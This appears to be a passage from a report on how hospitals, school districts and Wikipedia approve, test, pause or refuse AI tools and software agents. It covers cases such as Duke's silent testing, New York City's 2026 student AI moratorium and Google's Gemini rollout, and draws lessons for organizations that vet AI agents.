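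Hospitals kept using such tools. In 2025, 70 percent of American hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks, a category that includes sepsis warnings (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Federal certification rules for record software came to require a model card, a short description of an AI model for the people who use it. *The VIBE-HI framework*, an article on AI-written software in health care, reports that a rule proposed in December 2025 would remove this requirement. If the rule takes effect, hospitals will depend even more on their own tests.

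### Duke's checkpoints

Through its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight program, Duke Health keeps a registry of its algorithms and reviews each one at several points, from development or purchase through deployment and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that three specialized subcommittees support the main committee.

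*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases that a model goes through at Duke. For example, a team that has built a model to predict which patients will soon need intensive care first tests it on the records of past patients. In the second phase, which Duke calls silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients' data but doesn't affect their care. The team then has to demonstrate the model in practice before Duke deploys it generally.

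A silent test shows how a tool performs on current patients while its mistakes can't hurt them. An organization could test an AI agent the same way. For example, the agent could draft replies to customers for a month without sending any, and staff could compare the drafts with the replies they wrote themselves.

Duke reviewers also check for bias. Michael Cary, a nursing professor there, gives the example of algorithms that used past spending on patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Because many patients from marginalized groups had less access to care, less was spent on them, so the algorithms could underestimate their needs. A test of overall accuracy might not reveal this.

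Duke Health has a fast track for some tools. Its *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team may submit, such as training materials, screenshots and a fact sheet for users. The team also documents changes that might affect how regulators treat the tool, including changes to its input data, its interface, its recommended threshold and the decisions it is meant to support. The threshold is the score at which the tool raises an alarm, so lowering it could give nurses many more alarms even if the model stayed the same. An organization could keep a similar list of changes to document for agents, covering new tools, data sources and uses.

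Duke was managing 52 models by 2022, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the program, said in Hujber's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that "we do not move forward" if a tool's benefits are unclear or its risks are greater. That fundraising article does not mention how often the program has turned tools away.

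### A unanimous vote in Michigan

At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, requests go first to the co-chairs of the Clinical Intelligence Committee. Under the *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the co-chairs meet the requester, make sure the tool is needed and find out whether the hospital or one of its vendors already has something similar. They also check that there is clean, reliable data for a test.

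The committee then decides whether a new tool should run in the background. After six months it decides whether the tool is fit for clinical use. It can run several similar models side by side to compare them, but it prefers to put only one into practice.

The Michigan committee endorses a tool only if every voting member present approves, and at least six of the nine voting departments must attend. A motion at UCSF's drug committee needs only a third of the members, so an objector has far more power on the Michigan committee. But the Michigan committee can only endorse a tool or defer it. A deferral may amount to a refusal, as it can when an Amish bishop puts off a vote, but the requester can't be sure.

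The committee has influence partly because Michigan Medicine's technology department looks to it before committing staff or money to an AI tool. A sponsor who skips the vote may therefore have trouble getting the tool installed. The charter is much weaker on what happens after launch. It sets no time for re-review, unlike the guidelines for drug committees, and has no procedure for retiring a tool.

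### Questions for vendors in California

UCI Health, in Irvine, California, starts vetting AI at the purchasing stage. *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a long questionnaire that every vendor must complete on privacy, bias and how the algorithm works. Data scientists, AI researchers and technology staff examine the answers. Proposals that pass go to a committee that includes the heads of medicine and nursing, lawyers, compliance officers and operational managers.

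Deepti Pandita, who leads the committee, wants everyone who will use, maintain or govern a tool to have a seat on it. She starts by asking what problem the tool would solve. One approved use is drafting replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit. The system now generates nearly 40 percent of messages. Patients get a reply that a doctor has checked, provided the doctor still reads the drafts carefully when there are so many.

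### Missing counts of refusals

Published figures on refused or withdrawn AI tools are very scarce. Duke's 52 is the number of models it manages, and neither the Michigan charter nor the account of UCI Health includes any numbers. *Making AI Guidance a Part of Digital Health Governance* (Cheney, 2025) reports that Yale New Haven Health's committee can decline a proposal or send it back for more work, but gives no totals.

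Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these committees stop bad tools or mostly approve what reaches them. The Buenos Aires hospital's figures on drug requests show that publishing such counts is practical. An organization that vets AI agents could easily keep a log of requests, refusals and withdrawals, with the reason for each.

Benefits to patients are harder to establish. Yale New Haven adopted a tool that identifies inpatients at high risk of getting much worse, and deaths in its hospitals fell significantly over the following year. Lee Schwamm, who chairs the committee, said it was hard to tell whether the tool was responsible. He recommends choosing the main measure of success before adoption, as researchers do in a clinical trial. This keeps a hospital from picking whichever measure improved afterwards, though it doesn't show what caused the improvement.

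*AI Governance*, a set of lessons that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement gathered from ten health care organizations, similarly recommends explicit thresholds for going ahead or stopping. It also advises hospitals to judge a tool by what happens to patients, since an accurate prediction is of little use if nobody can act on it.

### Software that changes after approval

Schwamm told Cheney that AI tools are less predictable than an electrocardiogram machine, which gives consistent output once someone connects it to a patient. Unlike pills, AI tools can also change after approval.

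In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied Hyperscribe, an agent built into an electronic health record that listens to a patient's visit and turns the conversation into chart entries. Twenty clinicians reviewed 823 cases and wrote criteria for a good result in each. The developers used these criteria to compare seven versions of the agent, because changes had to pass such tests before deployment.

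The first four versions had median scores of 83 to 84 percent. The developers tried new instructions, a new data format and a different way of detecting sections of a note, but none of these raised the median. The fifth version used newer language models and scored about 95 percent. The weakest quarter of notes scored at most 50 to 58 percent in the earlier versions and at most about 81 percent in the fifth.

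This update improved the product, but the next one might make it worse. Either way, a hospital that had tested the fourth version would need to test the fifth to have current results. Shah works for Canvas Medical, which makes the product, so an independent test of the same versions would be stronger evidence. But few companies publish comparisons this detailed.

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria, including training. After that, testing each version cost only about $3,600 in computing. An organization could put effort into a good set of test cases for its agent, then rerun them whenever the vendor announces a new model.

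Tests before release missed some errors. One clinician reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. The developers traced such errors to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote the instructions and switched to a different speech-to-text supplier. Reports of the problem then fell. Over three months, error reports fell from 79 to 30 percent of all feedback, though there were only 107 comments in total, and clinicians who grow used to a fault may stop reporting it.

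American regulators partly address updates through *predetermined change control plans*. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that these plans let the maker of a medical device specify certain later modifications in advance, along with how it will test them. A hospital could ask for the same information in a contract, and an organization could ask an agent's vendor for it. Neither could rely on the plan to cover changes the vendor had not foreseen.

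### AI inside systems a hospital already owns

Unlike a new drug, AI often enters a hospital inside a product the hospital already uses. Richwine and colleagues found that 75 percent of hospitals that used AI in 2025 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their health record system. When a vendor adds an AI feature in an upgrade, nobody has to submit a request or sign a new contract.

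UCI Health staff check the safety and transparency of algorithms in the record system in what Pandita calls a "second pass." IHI recommends keeping a list of every AI tool in use. The list takes work to maintain because it must include features that no one requested. Schwamm estimated in 2025 that about 15 percent of Yale New Haven's digital health applications openly used AI, and said the share could reach 60 percent within a year. For this reason, his organization added AI to its existing review of digital tools instead of creating a separate one.

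### Which hospitals test AI on their own data

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent national figures on testing, from a 2024 survey of hospitals. About 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in their health records. Of those, 82 percent had tested at least a few models for accuracy with local data, and 74 percent had tested for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, and the differences between types of hospital were large.

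| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
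| Using another record vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Critical access hospitals are small, mostly remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. They tested less than larger hospitals, but independent hospitals tested least. Money and expertise probably explain much of this, since a hospital system can hire data scientists and share them among its hospitals.

The wording of the survey may also explain some of it. Hospitals reported tests that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large system could answer yes even if the test mainly used data from patients in another city. Because results can vary a lot by site, such a test is weaker reassurance than one on the hospital's own patients.

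Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using AI models that reported testing all or most of them rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. But in 2024, 15 percent did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. The person who answered was usually the hospital's head of information technology, who should be among the people most likely to know. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and nobody checked their answers against test records.

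About three-quarters of users named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee or task force, and 60 percent named department leaders. Several reviewers may catch more problems, but each may also assume that another has done the work.

Generative AI has since overtaken predictive AI. In 2025, 77 percent of hospitals used it, and 61 percent had it built into the health record, up from about 32 percent a year earlier. Richwine and colleagues measured how hospitals used these tools but did not report whether hospitals tested them. A hospital can check a sepsis warning against whether the patient developed sepsis. A visit summary is harder to check because someone has to know what the doctor and patient said.

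Hospitals that test carefully may adopt new tools more slowly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) looked at three practices: testing most models for accuracy, testing most for bias and monitoring most after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40 percent already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40 percent planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61 percent already used it. Ownership could explain part of this gap, because for-profit hospitals reported more testing than any other group and few of them used generative AI at the time.

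### Guidance from the accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has written guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that develops standards for the field. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* summarizes the main recommendations. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a team from several disciplines, match their scrutiny to the risk of each tool, protect patients' data, tell patients about the use of AI, and keep checking the tools for bias.

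The guidance is close to what Duke already does, so it matters most for hospitals without such a program. In the 1960s, accreditors went further with drugs by requiring hospitals to have an active committee. A similar requirement for AI would probably produce many more committees, but a small hospital could formally comply without having anyone who can test a model.

### North Country Hospital

North Country, a critical access hospital in Newport, Vermont, has no data science department or chief AI officer. In early 2025 it was considering an ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors asked whether patients had to consent. The hospital already obtained consent for human scribes, but it was unclear whether that consent covered recordings stored on a vendor's servers.

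The ethics committee recommended that patients be told and asked, and that the hospital create a separate AI committee. Batchelder and Dale describe the new committee in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*. Its members come from medicine, technology, operations, compliance and ethics. Some are enthusiasts, and others had hardly used AI before they joined. Batchelder and Dale found the newcomers useful because they asked basic questions about what could go wrong.

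Anyone who wants a tool fills in a form that describes its purpose, data and risks and names a "business owner" who will answer for it. The vendor completes a questionnaire about testing, security and how it maintains the model. Administrative tools that aren't used in decisions about patients can take a faster route. The committee recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral, and writes down its reasons. It reviews approved tools every year and after major upgrades, and the business owner reports the results.

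The committee decided how patients should consent to the scribe and made sure they could opt out. It also helped write rules against staff pasting patient information into public chatbots, and the technology department added technical safeguards.

The process is cheap because it relies on forms, meetings and existing staff. Its main weakness is that the committee asks vendors about their tests, but Batchelder and Dale describe no tests on North Country's own patients. The Michigan researchers' sepsis findings show why a vendor's claims may not be enough. A small hospital might address this by sharing a test with similar hospitals nearby, or by having staff check the tool's output by hand for its first few weeks.

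Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder runs a consulting firm that advises hospitals on these matters, so their account is favorable. They report no refusals. The committee will soon have more work, because the hospital is moving to Epic in spring 2027 and expects it to bring many new AI features.

### Agents on the wards

The tools in these records mostly give a score or draft text for a person to check. In 2026, vendors began to offer hospitals software that does more. In February, Oracle Health, another maker of health records software, gave its clinical agent the ability to create medical orders autonomously. In March, Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets any member of a health system's staff set up an AI agent without writing code. *The VIBE-HI framework* warns that such products let a clinician configure what would otherwise take months of engineering.

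Hospital leaders in a November 2025 survey considered unsupervised AI risky where patients' safety was at stake and preferred tools that support clinicians, according to *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Carta Healthcare, which sells health care AI, released the survey. Pandita likewise told Becker's that the "scary part" would be AI that functions independently without good guardrails.

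A committee that meets for 90 minutes a month, like Michigan Medicine's, could not examine every agent staff build. It could instead vet permissions, deciding what any agent on the platform may do. For example, it might let staff build agents that summarize charts, but require a full review, including a silent test, for any agent that creates orders. The committee would need to meet again only when someone wanted a new permission or the vendor changed what an existing one allowed. Hyperscribe's developers took a related approach by limiting their agent to a fixed set of actions in the chart.

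## Case reports from school districts that approved, paused or refused AI

American school districts make many of their decisions about AI tools in public meetings. This makes it easier for outsiders to learn what a district refused and why than it is with hospitals, which rarely publish figures on the AI tools they refuse. Most of the evidence comes from news reports, official transcripts and campaigners' accounts. It shows how districts decided, but not whether their decisions affected how much children learned.

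### How a district vets software

Suppose a fourth-grade teacher wants her pupils to use an app that listens to them read aloud and corrects their mistakes. A district with a full review process puts the app through five steps, though the order varies and some districts may skip steps.

One step is a privacy and security review. New York City created its review, the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), in 2023 for all outside technology vendors. Under New York City Public Schools' 2026–27 policy, reviewers confirm that the vendor has signed an agreement on student information, has explained what data it collects and how it protects them, and meets recognized security standards, all of which state law requires.

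A teaching review checks whether the app helps children learn and suits their age. ERMA doesn't cover this or check for bias. In March 2026 officials expected to have guidelines for both by June, but the September policy still said the city was committed to building them. Leslie Eaves works for the Southern Regional Education Board, a consortium of 16 states that publishes a checklist for buying AI. She told Education Week (2026) that "anything with AI is a risky click," so adults should test AI tools before students use them.

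In a pilot, a few classrooms use an app for a limited time. The school board votes on the contract, and the district adds the app to its list of approved software. School district employees in Palm Beach County, Florida, may use only tools that a Technology Clearinghouse Committee has approved, according to Pineapple Report's *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*. Teachers in New York can look up a tool on a staff website, and their school can apply for a review if it isn't listed.

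Large districts can struggle even to keep track of the AI products in their schools. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office, a reporter said that the city had no list of these products earlier that summer. The mayor replied that officials had now cataloged the nearly 40 products they would discontinue.

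Shared ratings, such as those in the EdTech Index, a directory of school software, are meant to spare districts from vetting each product from scratch. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, also tests AI products and rates their risks. These ratings can save a small district a lot of work, but a rating of last year's version may be out of date, and it can't show how a particular school will use the product.

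### New York's contract votes

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but by May its chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). For the next few years the city had no detailed AI policy, and some schools experimented on their own. The main public check was the Panel for Educational Policy, the city's school board, which votes on contracts.

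In December 2024 the panel was due to vote on a $1.9 million contract with EPS Learning for an AI tutor that listens to children read and gives them feedback. The city's comptroller, Brad Lander, who was running for mayor, objected. He said the Education Department should first evaluate whether such tools work, check their privacy protections and write a citywide policy. Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* reports that the department called his statement "knee-jerk" the next morning and withdrew the contract two hours later.

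By the company's count, 46,000 students in 162 city schools were already using the tutor. Greg Faulkner, who chaired the panel, said the city had not clearly shown that the tutor was effective in those schools. Years of use had produced little evidence for the panel's decision. The department could have given the panel more evidence by comparing reading progress in some of those schools with progress in similar schools without the tutor.

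The tutor, Amira, came back in October 2025 with two other AI products, Lumi and Kiddom. The panel approved none of them. Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner who had urged members to vote no, describes the meeting in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (Haimson, 2025). The chancellor had appointed her to a working group that was supposed to draft guidelines on AI. She writes that when the group asked which AI products the schools used, an official refused to provide the list because of non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

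A vetting group can't do much if it isn't allowed to know what is already in use. Organizations should check that their contracts with vendors of AI agents allow them to tell their own reviewers which agents they use.

Amira stayed in classrooms after the contract was voted down. Eleven months later, officials promised to switch off the AI features in a group of products that included Amira. A company that decides not to buy an agent should also decide whether employees may keep using it, for instance through free accounts.

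### The traffic-light guidance

In March 2026 the department published preliminary guidance that sorted uses of AI by color, according to a Chalkbeat story carried by Amsterdam News. Staff could go ahead with green uses, such as brainstorming lesson plans. Yellow uses, such as translating material for English learners, required a trained professional to check the output before students saw it. Red uses, including grading, discipline and counseling, were forbidden.

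Sorting by use makes sense because the same chatbot can draft a lesson plan or grade an essay. An organization could similarly sort an agent's permissions, using yellow for those that need approval before use.

The guidance was much vaguer about students. It put almost everything they might do with AI in the yellow category, which, according to Mills Rodrigo, left the decision to individual teachers. Whether students could use AI for homework was still undecided.

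Many parents objected more to the starting point than to the colors. Kelly Clancy, who founded Parents for AI Caution, said the city needed "a burden of proof about why this is good" and should show that AI was better for her children than a traditional classroom. Drug committees similarly compare a new drug with those already on the formulary. A petition for a two-year pause had about 1,500 signatures, and several local councils representing families passed resolutions for a moratorium.

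The city's outside advisory council on AI included Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped to sell to the schools. Their expertise may have been useful, but they had an interest in the outcome. UCSF, by comparison, doesn't even let drug company representatives request a drug.

In June the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, delayed the final guidance and admitted that the draft had "missed the mark." The district then paused software purchases over the summer.

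### The Oracle contract

In August 2026 the panel rejected a $1.65 million contract with Oracle, a business software company. Officials had said the contract came with no AI tools. They had also warned that rejecting it could disrupt "mission critical" systems, including a help center for more than 150,000 employees and an enrollment center that gets more than 1,000 calls a day. But members remained skeptical about data privacy and spending on AI, Chalkbeat reported.

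The privacy concern was relevant because enrollment records and personnel files are sensitive with or without AI. The concern about AI is harder to connect to the contract, which didn't include any. Members may have doubted what officials told them, or expected AI to be added later.

Both suspicions had some basis. The city's contract for Microsoft 365, a set of office programs, did not originally include AI chatbots but later did. The department had also kept information about AI products from its own working group. After that, people may not have put much trust in an official's assurance that a contract contained no AI.

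Still, general distrust is a poor way to vet technology, because it can block a help desk as easily as a chatbot. The panel's vote put services at risk a few weeks before school started. An organization whose reviewers begin refusing harmless requests should ask whether it has given them reason to distrust it. Showing them a full list of the agents in use would help, as would a contract term requiring a new decision before the vendor adds AI.

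### The moratorium and the five pilots

On September 2, 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool through eighth grade. It applies to about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of enrollment, according to K-12 Dive. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and children learning English keep the tools they need.

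New York City officials said they would discontinue more than 38 previously allowed programs or disable their AI components. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said the AI will be turned off in products that allow it, and schools will lose the other products entirely. Days before classes began, schools still didn't know exactly which tools would be affected, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

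High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and how to use it responsibly. Those in career programs may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision. The city also approved five pilots, and any high school may apply to join.

| Pilot | Expected use per student |
|---|---|
| Quill | 15 minutes a week, in one activity |
| Edia | 20 minutes a week, in class and never as homework |
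| Brisk Teaching | 20 to 40 minutes a week, in one or two sessions |
| Playlab | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | One class period a week for a semester |

At most 50,000 students, about 5 percent of the total, may take part in the pilots, and each student may join only one, according to City Hall's announcement (reposted by Hetzscholdt, 2026, as *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*). A new Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts will deliver policy recommendations in April 2027.

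These pilots are much closer to real trials than what the Amish usually do, because the city set limits on time and numbers before starting. The rule of one pilot per student is meant to limit exposure to AI, but it also makes results easier to interpret, since a student who improves can't have been using two of the tools at once.

The plans for learning from the pilots are weaker. As of its September policy, the city was still developing a "limited evaluation plan". Schools volunteer, so participating schools may have more enthusiastic teachers than others, and the city has not described a comparison group. The recommendations are due before the school year ends. Some of the limits are also loosely written. For example, Brisk's sessions last 10 to 15 minutes, so one or two a week would total 10 to 30 minutes, not 20 to 40.

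A coalition of parents, students and teachers that had campaigned for a longer pause called the pilots "dangerous". It said they lacked clear product evaluations, learning objectives and a way for families to opt in or out. Mamdani had said the pilots would have defined learning goals and that teachers had vouched for the programs. Both accounts of the learning goals could be right if the goals exist but the city has not yet published them.

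Campaigners wanted a two-year moratorium. When asked why it would last one year, Mamdani said the city would revisit it after a year and could extend or amend it. An end date forces a re-review, but the city will have to decide in 2027 even if there is little evidence by then.

An organization could test a new permission with a pilot like these. It might let an agent send up to 20 messages a day for one team for three months, and compare that team with a similar one that doesn't have the agent. It should write down how it will judge the results before the agent sends anything.

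### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school district, the country's second-largest, banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and by the following August was considering a more permissive policy. In March 2024 it launched its own AI tool, Ed, which was meant to report on each student's academic progress and create an individual plan. Education Week (2024) reported that the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, promised at the launch that Ed would "accelerate" students academically.

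AllHere, the company behind Ed, collapsed later that year amid allegations that it had mishandled student data. Vetting could have missed both problems. A privacy review that relies on a vendor's promises can't show what the vendor does with data once children start using the product, and even a careful review of the product alone won't reveal that the vendor may soon go out of business.

A district could guard against both problems by checking where the data go during a pilot and asking to see the company's financial accounts. The second check is easy to forget with AI agents, many of which come from young companies. Before a business lets a start-up's agent handle its invoices, it should know how it would process them if the start-up closed.

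In 2025, parents formed Schools Beyond Screens to press for more oversight of technology in the district. Some complained that an AI app had produced sexualized pictures when fourth graders used it for an assignment to make portraits of the storybook character Pippi Longstocking, according to The Star's *In backlash against tech in schools, parents are winning rollbacks* (2026). Adults might have caught this if they had tried the assignment first, as Eaves recommends.

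The Los Angeles school board voted unanimously in June 2026 to limit screen time, and set up a committee to recommend a policy on generative AI. When the committee first met, on September 2, staff told members that generative AI was already off limits to all students on district devices. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had imposed the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote.

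Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the previous year's policy was still in force. According to *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026), that policy let students aged 13 or older use approved AI tools after a course in digital citizenship and a review of the district's rules on responsible use. Another board member, Nick Melvoin, said he was somewhat uncomfortable because the decision "didn't really come from the board". Neither objected to the moratorium itself. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

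The block affects an estimated 378,000 students, but teachers can still use AI. Filtering software on the district's laptops stops students from opening any website or app it classifies as an AI tool (Dale, 2026). The filter also works on students' own devices, but only while they are signed in to a district account.

The district acted quietly again in November. Members of Schools Beyond Screens spoke at a committee meeting on Friday, November 13, and by Monday the AI summaries that Google places above its search results had disappeared from school devices. According to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), an Associated Press story, the group found out by asking parents to send videos of what their children's laptops showed, and the district then confirmed the change. The district called the suspension temporary, but the parents did not learn how long it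 would last.

Staff should be able to restrict a technology quickly, because a harmful tool can do a lot of damage before the next committee meeting. But they should also tell teachers and the board. Otherwise, a teacher may plan a lesson around a blocked tool, and the board can't review the block. An organization might let its security staff suspend an agent's permission immediately, provided they tell users the same day and the vetting group confirms or reverses the suspension at its next meeting.

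### Approved software that gained AI

Google created the biggest problem of this kind, because so many schools depend on its laptops, search engine and classroom software. PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds* describes how Google's AI search summaries appeared without any school having asked for them. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the AI in Google search on 180 homework assignments, and it completed every one. It also failed in all five categories of severe harm the institute tested, including missing signs of suicide risk. According to Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*, neither administrators nor parents could turn these features off.

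In August 2026 Google opened its Gemini chatbot to students of all ages in Google Classroom, which many schools use to set and collect work. Google had previously turned it on only for students 18 or older. The chatbot appeared only in districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or a related product, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). A district that had accepted Gemini in one product could therefore find it in Classroom too, where much younger children could use it.

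Google replied that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could switch Gemini off at any time. But a principal in Ohio learned about the change from a news story. Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." Microsoft instead keeps its chatbot, Copilot, off by default for school students, and administrators can turn it on only for those who are at least 13.

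If a busy administrator misses the announcement of a new feature, the default setting, on or off, determines whether the district has in effect approved or refused it.

In early November Google reversed course and said it would turn Gemini and search off by default for schools in the coming months. Administrators will be able to turn on each tool they want, but Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that search and AI are "deeply integrated" and that students in schools that ban AI will not have access to search. Hundreds of Google employees then signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn the AI features off, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Los Angeles Schools Block Google's AI Features, Consider Dropping Tech Giant's Products* (2026).

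Districts have found several partial solutions. Los Angeles probably used another company's software to hide the AI summaries in Google search. Fairfax County, Virginia, developed a browser plug-in that removes them. Amanda Kordeliski, who leads the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of the colleagues she had met with had kept the summaries but turned off the chat feature for students. Other districts are considering different search engines. New York's rule that a product must go if its AI can't be turned off is the simplest, but it would be very hard to apply to a product as widely used as Google search.

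Districts also have to maintain their workarounds, because the next update may break them. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes turning off generative AI for a whole district as very difficult and perhaps impossible. Tammy Wincup, whose company sells online safety services to schools, said administrators were playing "whack-a-mole" with Gemini because it appears on so many platforms.

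Pressure from large customers may work better than workarounds. Google reversed course two months after the country's two largest districts restricted AI, although the company said its purpose was to give schools more choice. In early December, Microsoft made its own safety and privacy commitments to schools, according to Keierleber in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Few organizations have that much influence over a vendor, but a smaller one can still ask, before it signs, that new features for its agents be off by default. It can also approve specific functions rather than a brand name, so that any new function added under the same name needs a new decision.

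### Seattle and Chicago

Seattle blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, within weeks of Los Angeles and New York. Baltimore and Oakland blocked it too. When districts act this close together, some are probably copying other districts instead of vetting the technology themselves. Copying can be sensible for a short pause, when a district has no time to investigate, but copied decisions shouldn't count as independent evidence that a technology is harmful. Mills Rodrigo writes that by September 2026, New York and Los Angeles were again more restrictive than most other districts.

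Chicago took a more permissive approach and wrote a guidebook on AI. It consulted AI for Education, a company that has helped more than 40 districts with their guidelines, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*. The company encourages districts to combine limits on use with lessons about how generative AI works.

According to Chalkbeat, the mayor's control of Chicago's schools ends on January 15, 2027, after nearly 32 years. Whoever runs the schools next could reconsider the district's guidebook.

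### The dispute over the bans

Parents and teachers who support the bans are mostly worried that AI will do children's thinking for them. Samuels made the same argument when he announced New York's moratorium, saying that children learn by struggling with hard problems. Some of the anger is about who decides. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said he had received dozens of complaints about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. He said the parents, teachers and principal at the school did not want the programs, but a small group within the Education Department pushed for them.

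Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem who belongs to the coalition behind the campaign, was very pleased with the policy overall. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade, wanted it to cover high schools too, because she thinks teenagers are especially vulnerable to chatbots they use as free therapy. These teachers are campaigners, so they may not speak for their colleagues, but the head of the national teachers' union also supported the policy.

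Jean-Claude Brizard, a former head of Chicago's schools who now runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, thinks the bans are a mistake. He told Education Week (2026) that children from better-off families will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer." He would prefer to train adults to guide students. New York's high school lessons partly address this concern, but a sixth grader will have to wait three years for them. Blocking AI on school devices also does little to keep students from using it for homework. The Ohio principal, Michael Martin, said nearly all his students could already get Gemini on their phones.

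Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, dislikes strict limits on screen time but sees the pause as a chance for New York to gather evidence about which tools work. Whether the city gets that evidence depends on how well it evaluates its pilots.

Neither side has much evidence about young children. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study that found benefits for elementary or middle school students, apart from company-sponsored research. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies find AI tutors improve learning, while others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Education Week reported on a new review that found fatal flaws in recent analyses favorable to AI in education.

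One objection to the bans is that the research cited for them did not study children. That is a reasonable objection to relying on essay-writing experiments, because a seven-year-old reading aloud to an AI tutor is doing something very different from an older student asking a chatbot for an essay. The tutor might help even if the chatbot does harm. But the objection doesn't show that AI helps young children, so its importance depends on whether supporters or opponents of AI have to prove their case. Clancy would keep AI out until somebody shows that it is better than ordinary teaching, so she sees a lack of studies as a reason to wait.

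State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former math teacher, said New York had more than a decade of research on smartphones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and he was glad the city was not waiting that long this time. Acting early is defensible when a mistake could affect hundreds of thousands of children. But because the ban covers every child up to eighth grade, the city's public schools have no similar group for comparison. New York could have learned more by letting a small number of middle schools, chosen at random from volunteers, keep one reading or math tool for the year.

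## Public logs of Wikipedia and open-source projects that license software agents

Programs called bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002. They repair links, archive old discussions and undo vandalism. On the English-language Wikipedia, a bot needs approval for each task before it may edit, and volunteers make the decision on public pages.

Wikipedia approves one task for one program with a named operator, whereas hospital committees and school boards usually approve a whole product. Wikipedia's approach is much closer to giving an AI agent a single permission.

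### One request from start to finish

In early 2013, Wikipedia articles still contained hidden links to the same article in other languages. A new central database, Wikidata, had made most of these links unnecessary. On February 14, Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German branch, asked permission for a program called Addbot to delete every link that Wikidata already held.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) reports that the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of volunteers, discussed the request and approved it within two days. Shoreland also got approval from Wikipedias in other languages and set up a public page showing where and when the bot would run. Between March 5 and March 25, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia, with no major objections.

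Two days is quick for a job of that size, but the task was simple and easy to describe. It was also the 32nd task Shoreland had proposed for Addbot, so the reviewers had a long record to consult.

### The usual steps

Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. The operator's request must state precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast, and should link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. Anyone may comment on the request.

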